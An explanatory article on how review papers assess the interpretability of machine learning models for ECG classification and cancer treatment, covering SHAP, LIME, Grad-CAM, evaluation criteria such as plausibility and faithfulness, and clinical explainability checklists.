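# How reviews of clinical machine learning judge whether models in cardiology and oncology are interpretable enough

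## What do these reviews assess, and what do they mean by interpretable?

Machine learning models in medicine take data about a patient, such as a tracing of the heartbeat or a list of mutations in a tumour, and return a prediction or a recommendation. Many of them give no reasons that a doctor could check. Several review articles in cardiology and oncology sort such models by how well a person can understand them, and some also grade the models. The grades depend on what the models are for, how the reviewers worked, and how they define "interpretable", which differs between reviews.

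### What the models do

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken from the skin. A standard ECG uses ten wires attached to the limbs and chest, and the machine derives twelve "leads" from them. Each lead is a graph of the heart's voltage over time, recorded from a different angle. A standard recording lasts ten seconds, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference.

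Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence on an electrocardiogram. The P wave is a small bump that appears first, as the electrical signal activates the atria, the upper chambers. The QRS complex is the sharp spike that follows as the signal passes through the ventricles, the lower chambers, and it normally lasts under 120 milliseconds. The ST segment is the flat stretch that comes next, before the ventricles recover electrically, and the T wave records that recovery.

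Cardiologists diagnose disease from these marks. In atrial fibrillation there are no distinct P waves and the beats come at irregular intervals. A QRS complex that is too wide can mean a block in one of the branches carrying the signal to the ventricles. An ST segment that is too high in two or more neighbouring leads suggests a heart attack, although inflammation of the heart and several other conditions also raise it. So for the classic diagnoses, cardiologists agree on where in the tracing a model should find its evidence.

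An ECG classifier takes the digital recording and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. At 500 samples a second, ten seconds of twelve leads comes to 60,000 numbers. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022) tabulates the main public datasets, whose lists range from 4 classes in a 2017 competition on single-lead recordings to 111 in its 2020 successor. Some newer models predict things that cardiologists don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists a weakened pumping function, high blood potassium and the risk of death among their outputs, and notes that interpretability matters particularly for these predictions. A doctor often has no textbook wave to compare such a prediction with.

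Precision oncology aims to use data from a patient's tumour, mostly mutations and gene expression (how active each gene is), to pick the drug most likely to work. Gimeno, Sada del Real and Rubio (2023), in *Precision oncology*, describe this as an assignment problem and explain why the usual machine learning methods fit it badly. If a model treats the best drug as a category to predict, recommending the second-best drug counts as just as wrong as recommending the worst. Predicting each drug's effect separately avoids this, but it is harder than necessary because the doctor only needs to know which drug is best.

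The data are also incomplete. Each patient receives only one or a few drugs, so nobody knows how the same patient would have responded to the others. Researchers can instead test many drugs on the patient's cells outside the body, but these tests leave out the interaction with the immune system.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* (Alharbi and Alfayez, 2025) covers models that try to detect the disease early or estimate survival, rather than choose drugs.

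### What the word "review" covers

In a systematic review, researchers set a question, a list of databases, search terms and rules for inclusion, then report each step so that others can repeat the search. Many follow PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for reporting such reviews. Ayano's group searched seven databases this way. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024) searched four databases for heart studies that used explanation methods, found 501 distinct papers and kept 213 for *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*.

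Researchers doing a scoping review also search by stated rules, but they ask a broader question, roughly what work exists on a topic and where the gaps are, and they usually do not grade each study's quality. Other reviews use looser methods. Alharbi and Alfayez ran what they call a focused search, mainly in PubMed, and left out two large databases because their institution had no access to them. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) searched separately for each topic in the outline of their "integrative review", *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, and included YouTube videos and company web pages as well as papers.

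The article by Gimeno and colleagues also has "review" in its title, but it mostly reports an experiment. They trained six drug-recommendation methods, including two they had invented for the paper, on the same leukaemia data and compared them.

Systematic reviewers base their verdicts on what the original researchers chose to measure, so they have little to assess if those researchers never checked their models' explanations. A head-to-head comparison puts every model through the same tests, but it covers few models. The one here also covers only one disease and was run by the inventors of two of the models it tested.

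### Models a person can follow, and explanations added afterwards

Some models are *inherently interpretable*, meaning they need no separate explanation. In *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023) trained several models on 698 samples from breast masses, each with nine cell features scored from 1 to 10. Their decision tree came down to one rule that anyone can apply by hand, which classifies a mass as malignant if the scores for "bare nuclei" and "cell size" are both at least 2, and as benign otherwise. A regression with few variables is similar, since each variable has a published weight.

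A model's interpretability depends as much on its size as on its type, though. Lu and colleagues note that a decision tree for a complex task can grow hundreds of branches, and a random forest, which combines many trees, is too complex for a reader to trace.

A *black-box model* is one that turns inputs into outputs in a way a person cannot follow. Deep neural networks are the standard example. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe a current ECG model with 90.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a cardiologist would learn nothing from reading them. Even with full access to the code and every parameter, a model's designers may be unable to say whether it responds to the ST segment or to some quirk of one hospital's recording machine.

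The usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, in which a second method explains the prediction after the model has been trained. The explanation can be *local*, covering one prediction for one patient, or *global*, covering the model's behaviour across all patients. The two can differ, since a feature that matters greatly on average may play no part in a particular patient's prediction, and the reverse also happens.

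### How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM work

Among the 213 heart studies that Salih and colleagues collected, the most common explanation method was SHAP, followed by Grad-CAM and LIME. All three are *attribution methods*, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. An *attribution map* shows these scores over the input, for instance as a heatmap on an ECG.

**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. SHAP gives the model the features one at a time and records how much the prediction changes with each. The change depends on which features the model already has, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

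A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk from two features, A and B. The estimate is 0.10 when the model is given neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.30** | **0.20** |

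So A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20. Together they make 0.50, exactly the distance from the starting risk of 0.10 to the final 0.60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that, given two further conditions, no other way of dividing up the prediction has it. For any number of features the same calculation reads

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

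where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when the model knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With two features both fractions are one half, which gives the plain average in the table.

The final scores in the example also don't show how A and B interact. Separately, A raises the risk by 0.20 and B by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits that extra 0.20 evenly between them. A simpler model that always added 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B would produce the same two scores for this patient, so a doctor reading them could not tell whether the features act independently or are dangerous only in combination.

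With 20 features, the formula covers about a million groups, so software estimates the values instead of computing them in full. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the prediction over plausible values of the missing features. Common versions of SHAP assume that features vary independently, which is false for blood markers that rise and fall together.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the black box with a simple model that is accurate only for inputs close to one case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many copies of the input with parts of it switched off and run the black box on each copy. They then fit a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts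 flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Someone has to choose which parts of the input LIME switches off, and that choice limits what its explanations can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch of the picture explains the label, because the tint is everywhere. An irregular heart rhythm probably raises the same problem on an ECG, since the irregularity lies in the spacing between beats and not in any single stretch of the tracing. Unlike SHAP's scores, LIME's don't have to add up to the prediction.

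**Grad-CAM** (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works only on convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters along a signal or across an image. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it for photographs in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The last filtering layer of such a network holds a set of maps, each marking where some learned pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the score for a chosen diagnosis would respond to a change in that map, then adds the weighted maps together. Stretching the total over the ECG produces a heatmap, which is coarse because the last filtering layer usually has far fewer positions than the recording. The heatmap also shows only location, so a bright ST segment could mean that the model responded to its height, slope or length.

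### Competing definitions

The reviews disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no "clear and widely-accepted definitions" of either term, and then supply their own. Ayano and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. The other reviews distinguish between them, but in different ways.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
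| --- | --- | --- |
| Salih and colleagues | How far people can understand the output | "understanding the internal mechanism and the behavior of a system" |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether we can "understand the reasoning behind the model's prediction" | Whether we can describe the model's elements, such as its training data and weights |
| Alharbi and Alfayez | "models whose internal structure is directly understandable by humans" | Post-hoc methods applied to black boxes |
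| Gimeno and colleagues | Accuracy, range of usable data, explainability and ease of implementation, taken together | One of those four parts |

Salih and colleagues, writing on cardiology, and Alharbi and Alfayez, writing on pancreatic cancer, nearly swap the meanings of "explainability" and "interpretability." Salih and colleagues use "explainability" for understanding the inside of the model, which Alharbi and Alfayez call "interpretability." Alharbi and Alfayez also use "explainability" inconsistently. They first list decision trees as a built-in type of explainability method, but later reserve the term for techniques applied after training.

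The reviews would classify a deep network that reads ECGs and comes with a Grad-CAM heatmap differently. Ayano and colleagues include such systems in their survey of interpretable machine learning. Under the pancreatic cancer definition, the same system is explainable but not interpretable, because the heatmap is an added tool and the network itself remains opaque. Under Salih's definition, it could count as interpretable if doctors understand what it shows them, even if nobody understands the mechanism. Lu and colleagues set a stricter test, since they want people to "consistently predict model outputs", which a heatmap alone may not allow. Gimeno's group would have excluded the system from their comparison because they ruled out neural networks at the start as too difficult to understand.

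Counting accuracy as part of interpretability is the most unusual of these. Gimeno and colleagues defend it: "An 'interpretable' method with low accuracy becomes irrelevant." That is a fair point about usefulness, since a clear rule that picks the wrong leukaemia drug helps nobody. But if the definition includes accuracy, a model can become more "interpretable" by predicting better while being no easier to follow, and it is harder to ask whether a clinic is giving up accuracy for a model it can read. Their article also contains a narrower definition, under which a method is interpretable if it provides the criteria that lead to its decision, even if it is a short decision tree that recommends poor drugs.

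## What criteria do reviewers use to judge an explanation?

Researchers have often judged explanations by intuition. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described this standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three kinds of evaluation to replace it. Reviewers of medical AI still use this scheme, with some additions and one change of meaning.

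### Who does the judging

In an *application-grounded* evaluation, experts use the explanation while doing their real job. Cardiologists might diagnose patients from ECGs, some with the model's explanations and some without, while the researchers compare their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people. They regard this kind of evaluation as strong evidence, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

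A *human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can do. Researchers might show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an input with its explanation and ask what the model will predict. They might also ask what would have to change for the model to predict something else.

In a *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers compute a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, without testing the explanation on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when researchers have already validated the proxy in experiments with people. Otherwise, researchers could produce shallower and shallower trees without knowing whether anyone finds them easier to follow.

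Salih and colleagues call this last kind proxy-grounded. In their review of heart studies, they count any assessment by clinicians as expert-grounded. That is a looser standard than application-grounded evaluation, because a cardiologist who looks at a few heatmaps and approves of them counts as much as one who uses them to diagnose patients. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, a survey of 42 papers, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases. They call it a real task when the medical professional makes a decision about a patient, and a proxy task when the professional only gives an opinion of the system, which is weaker evidence that the explanation helps.

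Salih and colleagues also added two categories. In a *literature-grounded* evaluation, researchers compare the explanation with earlier publications. If SHAP ranks age and blood pressure as the strongest predictors of heart failure, they cite studies that found the same. Salih and colleagues would accept this only as additional confirmation, because researchers may cite only the publications that agree. In a *guideline-grounded* evaluation, researchers assess the explanation by following a published list of steps, some of which need experts and some only a computer. However, Salih and colleagues did not use the guideline-grounded category when they sorted their 213 heart studies.

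### Criteria that need a person's judgement

*Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with what experts expect. The simplest way to measure it is to have clinicians rate explanations. Another way is for an expert to outline the important region of an image once, so that a computer can compare any number of heatmaps with the outline. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, did this for MRI scans of brain tumours and knees. One of their measures is the share of a heatmap's weight that falls inside the outline, so a heatmap with 60% of its weight on the tumour scores 0.6. They avoided the more common *intersection over union*, which divides the area where the heatmap and outline overlap by the total area the two cover. On that measure, a heatmap also scores lower if it leaves part of the outline unmarked, so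 the measure only works well with exact outlines.

*Clinical relevance* is whether the explanation supports the decision the doctor has to make. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a model that assesses breast density. Its explanation has to mark the dense tissue, and marking something else in the breast might look reasonable but would not help. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) adds a related criterion, actionability. A long hospital stay can predict that a patient will get worse, but it gives the doctor nothing to act on. Researchers measure both criteria mostly by asking clinicians, for instance by calculating the percentage of explanations that clinicians accept.

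*Simulatability* is whether a person can predict what the model will do. The two-threshold breast-mass rule of Lu and colleagues is easy to simulate. For a more complex model, researchers give participants an input and an explanation and count how often the participants predict the output correctly. Salih and colleagues instead describe the task as predicting the *explanation* for a given input. That test seems too easy to pass, because a user could learn that a heatmap always marks the QRS complex without knowing which diagnosis the model will give.

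*Completeness* has two different meanings. For Salih and colleagues, an explanation is complete if users have full details of the data, the model, the explanation method and its limitations, and know how to read the result. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) call an explanation complete if it contains enough information to work out the model's output for a given input. A Grad-CAM heatmap with a thorough manual could meet the first definition but would fail the second, because users can't work out the model's diagnosis from a heatmap.

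*Simplicity* usually means that an explanation has few parts. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) measures it by counting the features whose scores exceed a set fraction of the largest score. If the scores are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, two features count at a 10% threshold and all three count at a 5% threshold. Salih and colleagues use "simplicity" to mean whether the task is familiar enough for people to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Their term "complexity" is closer to the usual meaning of simplicity, and it includes how long a person needs to understand the explanation.

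### Criteria that a computer can measure

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers usually don't know what the model computes, so faithfulness is hard to measure and they have to use indirect tests.

Qureshi and colleagues rebuild the model's prediction from the explanation and measure the gap between the two:

$$\text{score fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\big|P_h(x_i)-P_M(x_i)\big|\Big)$$

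Here $N$ is the number of patients, $P_h(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives for patient $i$, and $P_M(x_i)$ is the probability rebuilt from the explanation. A score of 1 is a perfect match. SHAP automatically scores 1 for the tree-based model tested, because the values it assigns to the features always add up to the prediction.

That makes the measure less informative than it looks. If a software bug swapped the scores of features A and B in the earlier SHAP example, the total would still be right and fidelity would still be perfect, but the wrong feature would appear more important.

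In a *perturbation test*, researchers alter the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's performance falls. Jin and colleagues removed parts of their scans from the most to the least important and plotted the model's performance at each step. They then repeated this in random order and compared the areas under the two curves. For one brain tumour model, the area was 0.87 with random removal but only 0.18 when they followed an estimate of Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP also estimates, so that method had clearly found regions the model needed. For one of the knee models, the best of the 16 methods they tested beat random removal by only 0.05.

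Such tests can mislead because a scan with parts removed differs from the training data, and performance may fall simply because the input is unfamiliar. *Remove and retrain* (ROAR) addresses this problem. Researchers delete the marked features from the data, train a new model on the remaining data and measure how much accuracy falls. A sharp fall suggests that the features were informative.

However, ROAR is probably poorly suited to ECGs. Four of the twelve leads are arithmetic combinations of two others, so if researchers deleted the P wave from one of these four, a new model could recover it from the remaining leads. Accuracy would hardly change, even if the original model had depended on that P wave. ROAR also measures the accuracy of a newly trained model rather than the one doctors would use.

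Researchers can also test explanations on a case built to show which information the model uses. Jin and colleagues generated artificial brain scans in which the tumour's shape indicated its grade. In one type of MRI image, T1C, the shape always matched the correct grade, and in another, FLAIR, it matched 70% of the time. They then tested the trained model on scans where only one of the two images showed the correct shape. The model was right 99% of the time when that image was T1C and never when it was FLAIR. It was therefore relying on T1C alone, and an explanation that gave weight to FLAIR would be wrong.

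Lago and colleagues describe a check that takes less effort: replacing the model's learned parameters with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so its explanations should change. If they don't, the explanations didn't depend on what the model had learned.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when researchers slightly alter the input or retrain the model. Lago and colleagues varied the X-ray dose and the rotation of artificial mammograms, and the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Qureshi and colleagues added small random noise to patients' data and summed the changes in the feature scores. They caution that such noise ignores categories and physiological limits, so the result is weak evidence about differences between real patients. Stability alone is also a poor reason to trust an explanation, since a heatmap that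 marked the same spot on every ECG would be perfectly stable.

The terminology is confusing here as well. Lago and colleagues call stability "consistency". Qureshi and colleagues use that word for agreement between two explanation methods, and Salih and colleagues use it partly for agreement between explanations of different models.

The *normalized movement rate* measures how much a ranking of possibly correlated predictors changes as the top ones are removed. Researchers remove the top predictor, rank the rest again, record how far they have moved, and repeat. For example, a heart model might rank systolic blood pressure first and diastolic pressure near the bottom. Because the two rise and fall together, the explanation method may have attributed information that both contain to systolic pressure. If diastolic pressure moves to the top once systolic is removed, the first ranking was misleading.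 A rate near 1 means the predictors moved a lot, while a rate near 0 means either that the method handles correlation well or that the predictors were independent to begin with.

*Computation time* is the easiest of these criteria to measure. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, suggests a limit of two seconds for emergency triage. A fast method may be less accurate, so the limit can also affect faithfulness.

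### When plausibility and faithfulness conflict

Suppose a team trains a model to distinguish a normal heart rhythm from atrial fibrillation. Most of the normal recordings come from one clinic, whose machine leaves a faint electrical hum in lead V6. The model learns to classify recordings with the hum as normal. For one such recording, an attribution method produces a heatmap that marks the P wave in lead II. A cardiologist would look in the same place, because atrial fibrillation has no distinct P waves. The heatmap is therefore very plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model does not use the P wave.

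A perturbation test would show that the model relies on the hum rather than the P wave. If the team flattened the P wave, the model's score for a normal rhythm might stay at 0.95, while filtering out the hum might lower it to 0.40. Without the test, doctors would have good reason to trust the model until it called a patient with atrial fibrillation normal because the recording came from the clinic's machine.

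A second attribution method might mark the hum in V6 instead. Cardiologists would rate that heatmap as nonsense, even though it is the accurate one and would give them a reason not to use the model. If the team chose between the two methods by asking cardiologists which heatmaps looked better, it would choose the less accurate method.

An implausible explanation doesn't always reveal a fault in the model, though. Jin and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may contradict current medical knowledge because the model has found something new. This is a real possibility for ECG models that predict weakened heart pumping. Reviewers can't use plausibility alone to tell whether such a model has made a discovery or is relying on noise from the recording equipment.

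Other criteria conflict too. In the comparison by Qureshi and colleagues, LIME gave simpler but less faithful explanations than SHAP. They also tested Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule such as "over 40 and female". The rule's *precision* is how often the model makes the same prediction for other patients who fit the rule, and its *coverage* is the share of patients who fit. Stricter rules had higher precision but covered fewer people. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness, because if a model responds very differently to two nearly identical recordings, a faithful explanation has to change as well.

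### Frameworks that combine the criteria

Markus and colleagues divide explainability into interpretability and fidelity, and require both. An explanation is interpretable if it is clear, meaning that it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases, and parsimonious, meaning that it is compact. It has fidelity if it is complete, in their sense, and sound, meaning true to the model. They also identify which of these properties each kind of explanation has by definition and which ones researchers can test with a general measure.

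| Kind of explanation | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently interpretable model | Met, if it gives one rationale | Testable | Met | Met |
| Simple model fitted to the whole black box | Met, if it gives one rationale | Testable | Met | Testable |
| Simple model fitted near one case, such as LIME | No measure | Testable | Met | Testable |
| Attribution across all patients | Met | Met, if features are understandable | No measure | Testable |
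| Attribution for one patient, such as SHAP | Testable | Met, if features are understandable | No measure | Testable |
| Examples that illustrate the whole model | Met | Met, if examples are understandable | No measure | No measure |
| Examples for one patient | No measure | Met, if examples are understandable | No measure | No measure |

Only an inherently interpretable model is both complete and sound by definition. Markus and colleagues say that attribution methods are not complete because they give only a partial explanation. They rate these methods higher on parsimony, which makes sense for features such as age or blood pressure. However, an ECG heatmap can score every voltage in the recording separately, and a single voltage means nothing to a cardiologist. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues later used these criteria to test ECG heatmaps in *Signal or noise?* (2026).

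The *Clinical XAI Guidelines* of Jin and colleagues, which draw on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, have five criteria: understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness (their word for faithfulness), informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Informative plausibility, the most original of these, means that an explanation should look right when the model is right and wrong when the model is wrong, so that doctors can use it to catch errors. Researchers measure it by testing whether plausibility rises and falls with the quality of the model's decisions, so a heatmap that always looks convincing would fail.

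Jin and colleagues insist on truthfulness first. If an explanation is unfaithful to the model, a doctor may reject a correct prediction because the explanation looks silly, or accept a wrong one because it looks sensible. None of the 16 heatmap methods they tested met the standard for truthfulness or informative plausibility, so they could not recommend any of them for clinical use.

Heatmaps passed on understandability because a neurosurgeon who collaborated with the team had picked them as an understandable format, which is weak evidence. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants gave heatmaps an average of 2.73 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 3.67 for a plain box around the finding.

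Lago and colleagues order the tests differently, starting with stability, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and only ask doctors to try explanations that have passed all three. This saves doctors' time. But in the ECG example, the heatmap that marked the hum would fail on plausibility, and nobody would find out that it was accurate. Lago and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because they also say that evaluators should assess plausibility and fidelity independently, and give the example of a heatmap that correctly shows a flawed model using patient information in the background of an image. Jin's order is safer, since it would keep that heatmap. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks for any of the tests and leave developers to justify their own for each application.

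Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, start from the users. They argue that transparency is a relationship between a model and the person using it, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. Their guideline, INTRPRT, takes its name from six themes: incorporation of users into the design, interpretability techniques, target users, reporting of the evaluation, prior evidence about users, and the medical task. It also grades how well a team has justified its choice of explanation:

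| Level | What the team knows about its users |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing; it did no research on them |
| 1 | The results of a single round of research, such as a survey, with no further feedback |
| 2 | Published evidence, such as clinical guidelines or studies of similar systems |
| 3 | Feedback from users throughout development |

A team working on atrial fibrillation could reach level 2 by basing its explanations on the published diagnostic criteria. A team predicting something doctors cannot see on an ECG has no such criteria, so it would have to test its ideas with users. Even level 3 doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, and Chen and colleagues ask for a separate check of whether it is correct, especially if a second model produces it.

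The newer CLIX-M checklist, by Brankovic and colleagues, has 14 items for authors and reviewers of papers. It covers the explanation's purpose, clinical value, reliability and use in finding faults in the model. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. The "correctness" item means agreement with a known answer, which for images is the overlap with the region known to matter. This is much closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. None of the 14 items directly requires a test of faithfulness, so the misleading P-wave heatmap could do well on the checklist.

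Authors can also apply a checklist to their own work, as one team did in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar in diabetes. Clinicians reviewed the model's decision paths, and the team searched the literature for support for the model's thresholds, such as a temperature of 36°C. The team concluded that the patterns were "mechanistic clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations" and that the study satisfied CLIX-M on plausibility. Agreement with clinicians and earlier papers can't establish that the patterns are mechanistic. Brankovic and colleagues call their checklist provisional and want a panel of experts to develop it further.

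Explainability is also one of six principles in FUTURE-AI, a broader set of guidelines for trustworthy medical AI. The imaging version, *FUTURE-AI* (2021), recommends that developers consult clinicians early and test explanations quantitatively, for instance with a score based on perturbation. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, the guidelines do not require every system to be explainable, but developers should discuss whether explainability is needed before they build the model. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes that FUTURE-AI puts data documentation under a different principle, traceability. Part of what Salih and colleagues call completeness would therefore fall under traceability rather than explainability.

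### What a reviewer can check from a paper

Most reviewers have only the published article. They can count the variables in a regression or the branches in a printed tree. They can also check whether the article names the intended users, reports timings for the explanations, or cites earlier findings that agree with them.

A cardiologist can judge whether the heatmaps in a paper's figures are plausible, but the authors chose those heatmaps, and a reviewer can't tell how the others looked. Chen and colleagues found that many of the 68 imaging studies they reviewed supported their claims about transparency with only a few illustrative examples.

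A reviewer can't judge an explanation's faithfulness or stability from a figure. Lago and colleagues note that researchers can test both on data they already have. A reviewer can repeat those tests only if the authors share the model and the data, and otherwise has to rely on the tests they report. Checking whether an explanation helps doctors requires a new experiment with people. Even when the authors have run one, they may not report enough detail for a reviewer to judge it. Babakov and colleagues found that researchers often left out details such as the interface participants saw and seldom tested whether their results were statistically significant.

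A reviewer who reads only the article could therefore easily approve the P-wave heatmap and would be unlikely to discover the hum. A small decision tree printed in full is much safer to review, because the tree is the model and no separate explanation can misrepresent it.

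## How have reviews of ECG classification judged explainable models?

Ayano and colleagues published their review in December 2022, when few people had surveyed explanations of ECG models. Two earlier surveys of explanation methods in healthcare had discussed only one ECG study each. Ayano's group concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and that researchers had not tested them rigorously. Later reviewers of ECG models have asked broader questions and reached much the same conclusion.

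### The questions and the search

Ayano and colleagues asked which ECG datasets are freely available, which explanation methods researchers use on ECGs, how far these methods have come in supporting a diagnosis with evidence, and what limits them. They searched for journal articles from 2018 to 2022, combining "explainable" and "interpretable" with terms for machine learning, heart disease and ECGs. Their printed search string for the MDPI database has "CG signal" instead of "ECG signal". This may only be a misprint, but if they ran the search that way, they could have missed papers.

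Studies had to "quantify the interpretability performance" of their methods to be included, but the reviewers can't have enforced this rule strictly. Their results tables list 43 applications of explanation methods, some from the same paper. Of these, 30 are listed under visual evaluation, mostly with no measurement of how good the explanation was. Strict enforcement would have left few studies and made the field look better than it is.

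### How they sorted the methods

In their review, Ayano and colleagues sort methods by how they present the explanation, whether it is local or global, whether the method works on any model or only one type, and whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a second method. The explanation can be presented as a score for each feature, the model's own learned parameters, a highlighted stretch of the ECG, or an example.

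Grad-CAM and its close relatives were the most popular group, with 17 of the 43 applications. SHAP had eight and LIME two. The other methods work differently:

| Method | How it explains a prediction | Weakness noted by the reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | Calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if each voltage changed slightly | A small shift in the recording can change the map |
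| Occlusion map | Replaces one stretch of the recording at a time and records the change in the score | Slow to compute |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes the final score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed | Noisy maps, and someone has to choose the rule for dividing the score |
| Attention | Uses weights the network has learned for the parts of the recording | Adds computation |
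| Permutation importance | Shuffles one feature among the patients and measures how much the model's errors increase | Needs the correct diagnoses, and can mislead if features are correlated |
| Counterfactual example | Finds the smallest change to the input that would change the diagnosis | Several different examples may fit the same patient |

A saliency map treats the model as if it were a straight line near the patient's recording:

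$$y_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $y_c$ is the score for diagnosis $c$, and $w$ is the gradient, whose values make up the map. The reviewers warn of *gradient saturation*. Suppose a model's score for a heart attack rises with ST-segment elevation up to 2 mm and then levels off. At 4 mm, a slight change in elevation doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the ST segment blank even though it is the reason for the diagnosis.

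An occlusion map would reveal this, because replacing the whole ST segment with a flat baseline would lower the score. But occlusion can also miss important parts of a recording. If a recording contains two premature beats and the model needs only one to make the diagnosis, hiding either beat alone leaves the score unchanged, so the map shows neither as important. Because two sensible methods can explain the same model differently, researchers need some way to test the methods.

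Some labels in Ayano and colleagues' taxonomy are doubtful. They say that model-agnostic methods work without a model's internal parameters, yet they put saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation in this group, and both need access to a neural network's internals. They also class attention as "intrinsic". Attention weights come from inside the model, but the rest of the network is a black box, so an attention-based ECG classifier is not inherently interpretable the way a short decision tree is.

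### Five ways of evaluating the explanations

Ayano and colleagues found five kinds of evaluation in the ECG literature. The most common was *visual observation*, in which someone compares the highlighted ECG with what is known about the disease. The reviewers say this counts as validation only if an expert does it. Among the 30 applications they list, they credit only one team, Bleijendaal and colleagues, with having a cardiologist check the result. That team's model was built to detect a heart muscle disease linked to the phospholamban gene, and its occlusion maps matched the cardiologist's assessment reasonably well.

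Without such a check, it can be unclear why explanations disagree. Lopes and colleagues trained a model to detect the same disease, and Grad-CAM indicated that the QRS complex mattered most, whereas other researchers had reported that detection depends on the T wave. The models may have used different evidence, or one of the explanation methods may have been wrong, and researchers can't tell which by looking at the heatmaps.

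Researchers also chose which explanations to show. Yao and colleagues trained a model on nine classes and showed its explanations for three. Sangha and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to 25 recordings of bundle branch block, all of which the model had classified correctly. Testing for what Jin and colleagues call informative plausibility requires incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

In a *feature effect* evaluation, researchers compare the features that a method ranks highly with existing medical knowledge. This is close to what Salih's group calls literature-grounded evaluation. Some studies did not make this comparison. *An Interpretable Hand-Crafted Feature-Based Model for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Rouhi, Clausel and colleagues, 2021) used measurements defined in advance by people rather than patterns learned by a network. Its aim was to find a smaller set of features and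 give cardiologists "tangible information" about each classification. The researchers ranked the features in different ways and compared the rankings by how well a model performed with the features each one selected. Ayano and colleagues note that the study did not evaluate whether the explanations were clear or sound. Good performance with fewer features shows that those features are informative, but a cardiologist might still find the explanation confusing.

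Elul and colleagues used *attention scores* to compare an attention mechanism with Grad-CAM, and to find which leads mattered for atrial fibrillation and two kinds of fast heart rhythm. An attention layer gives each part of the recording a raw score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

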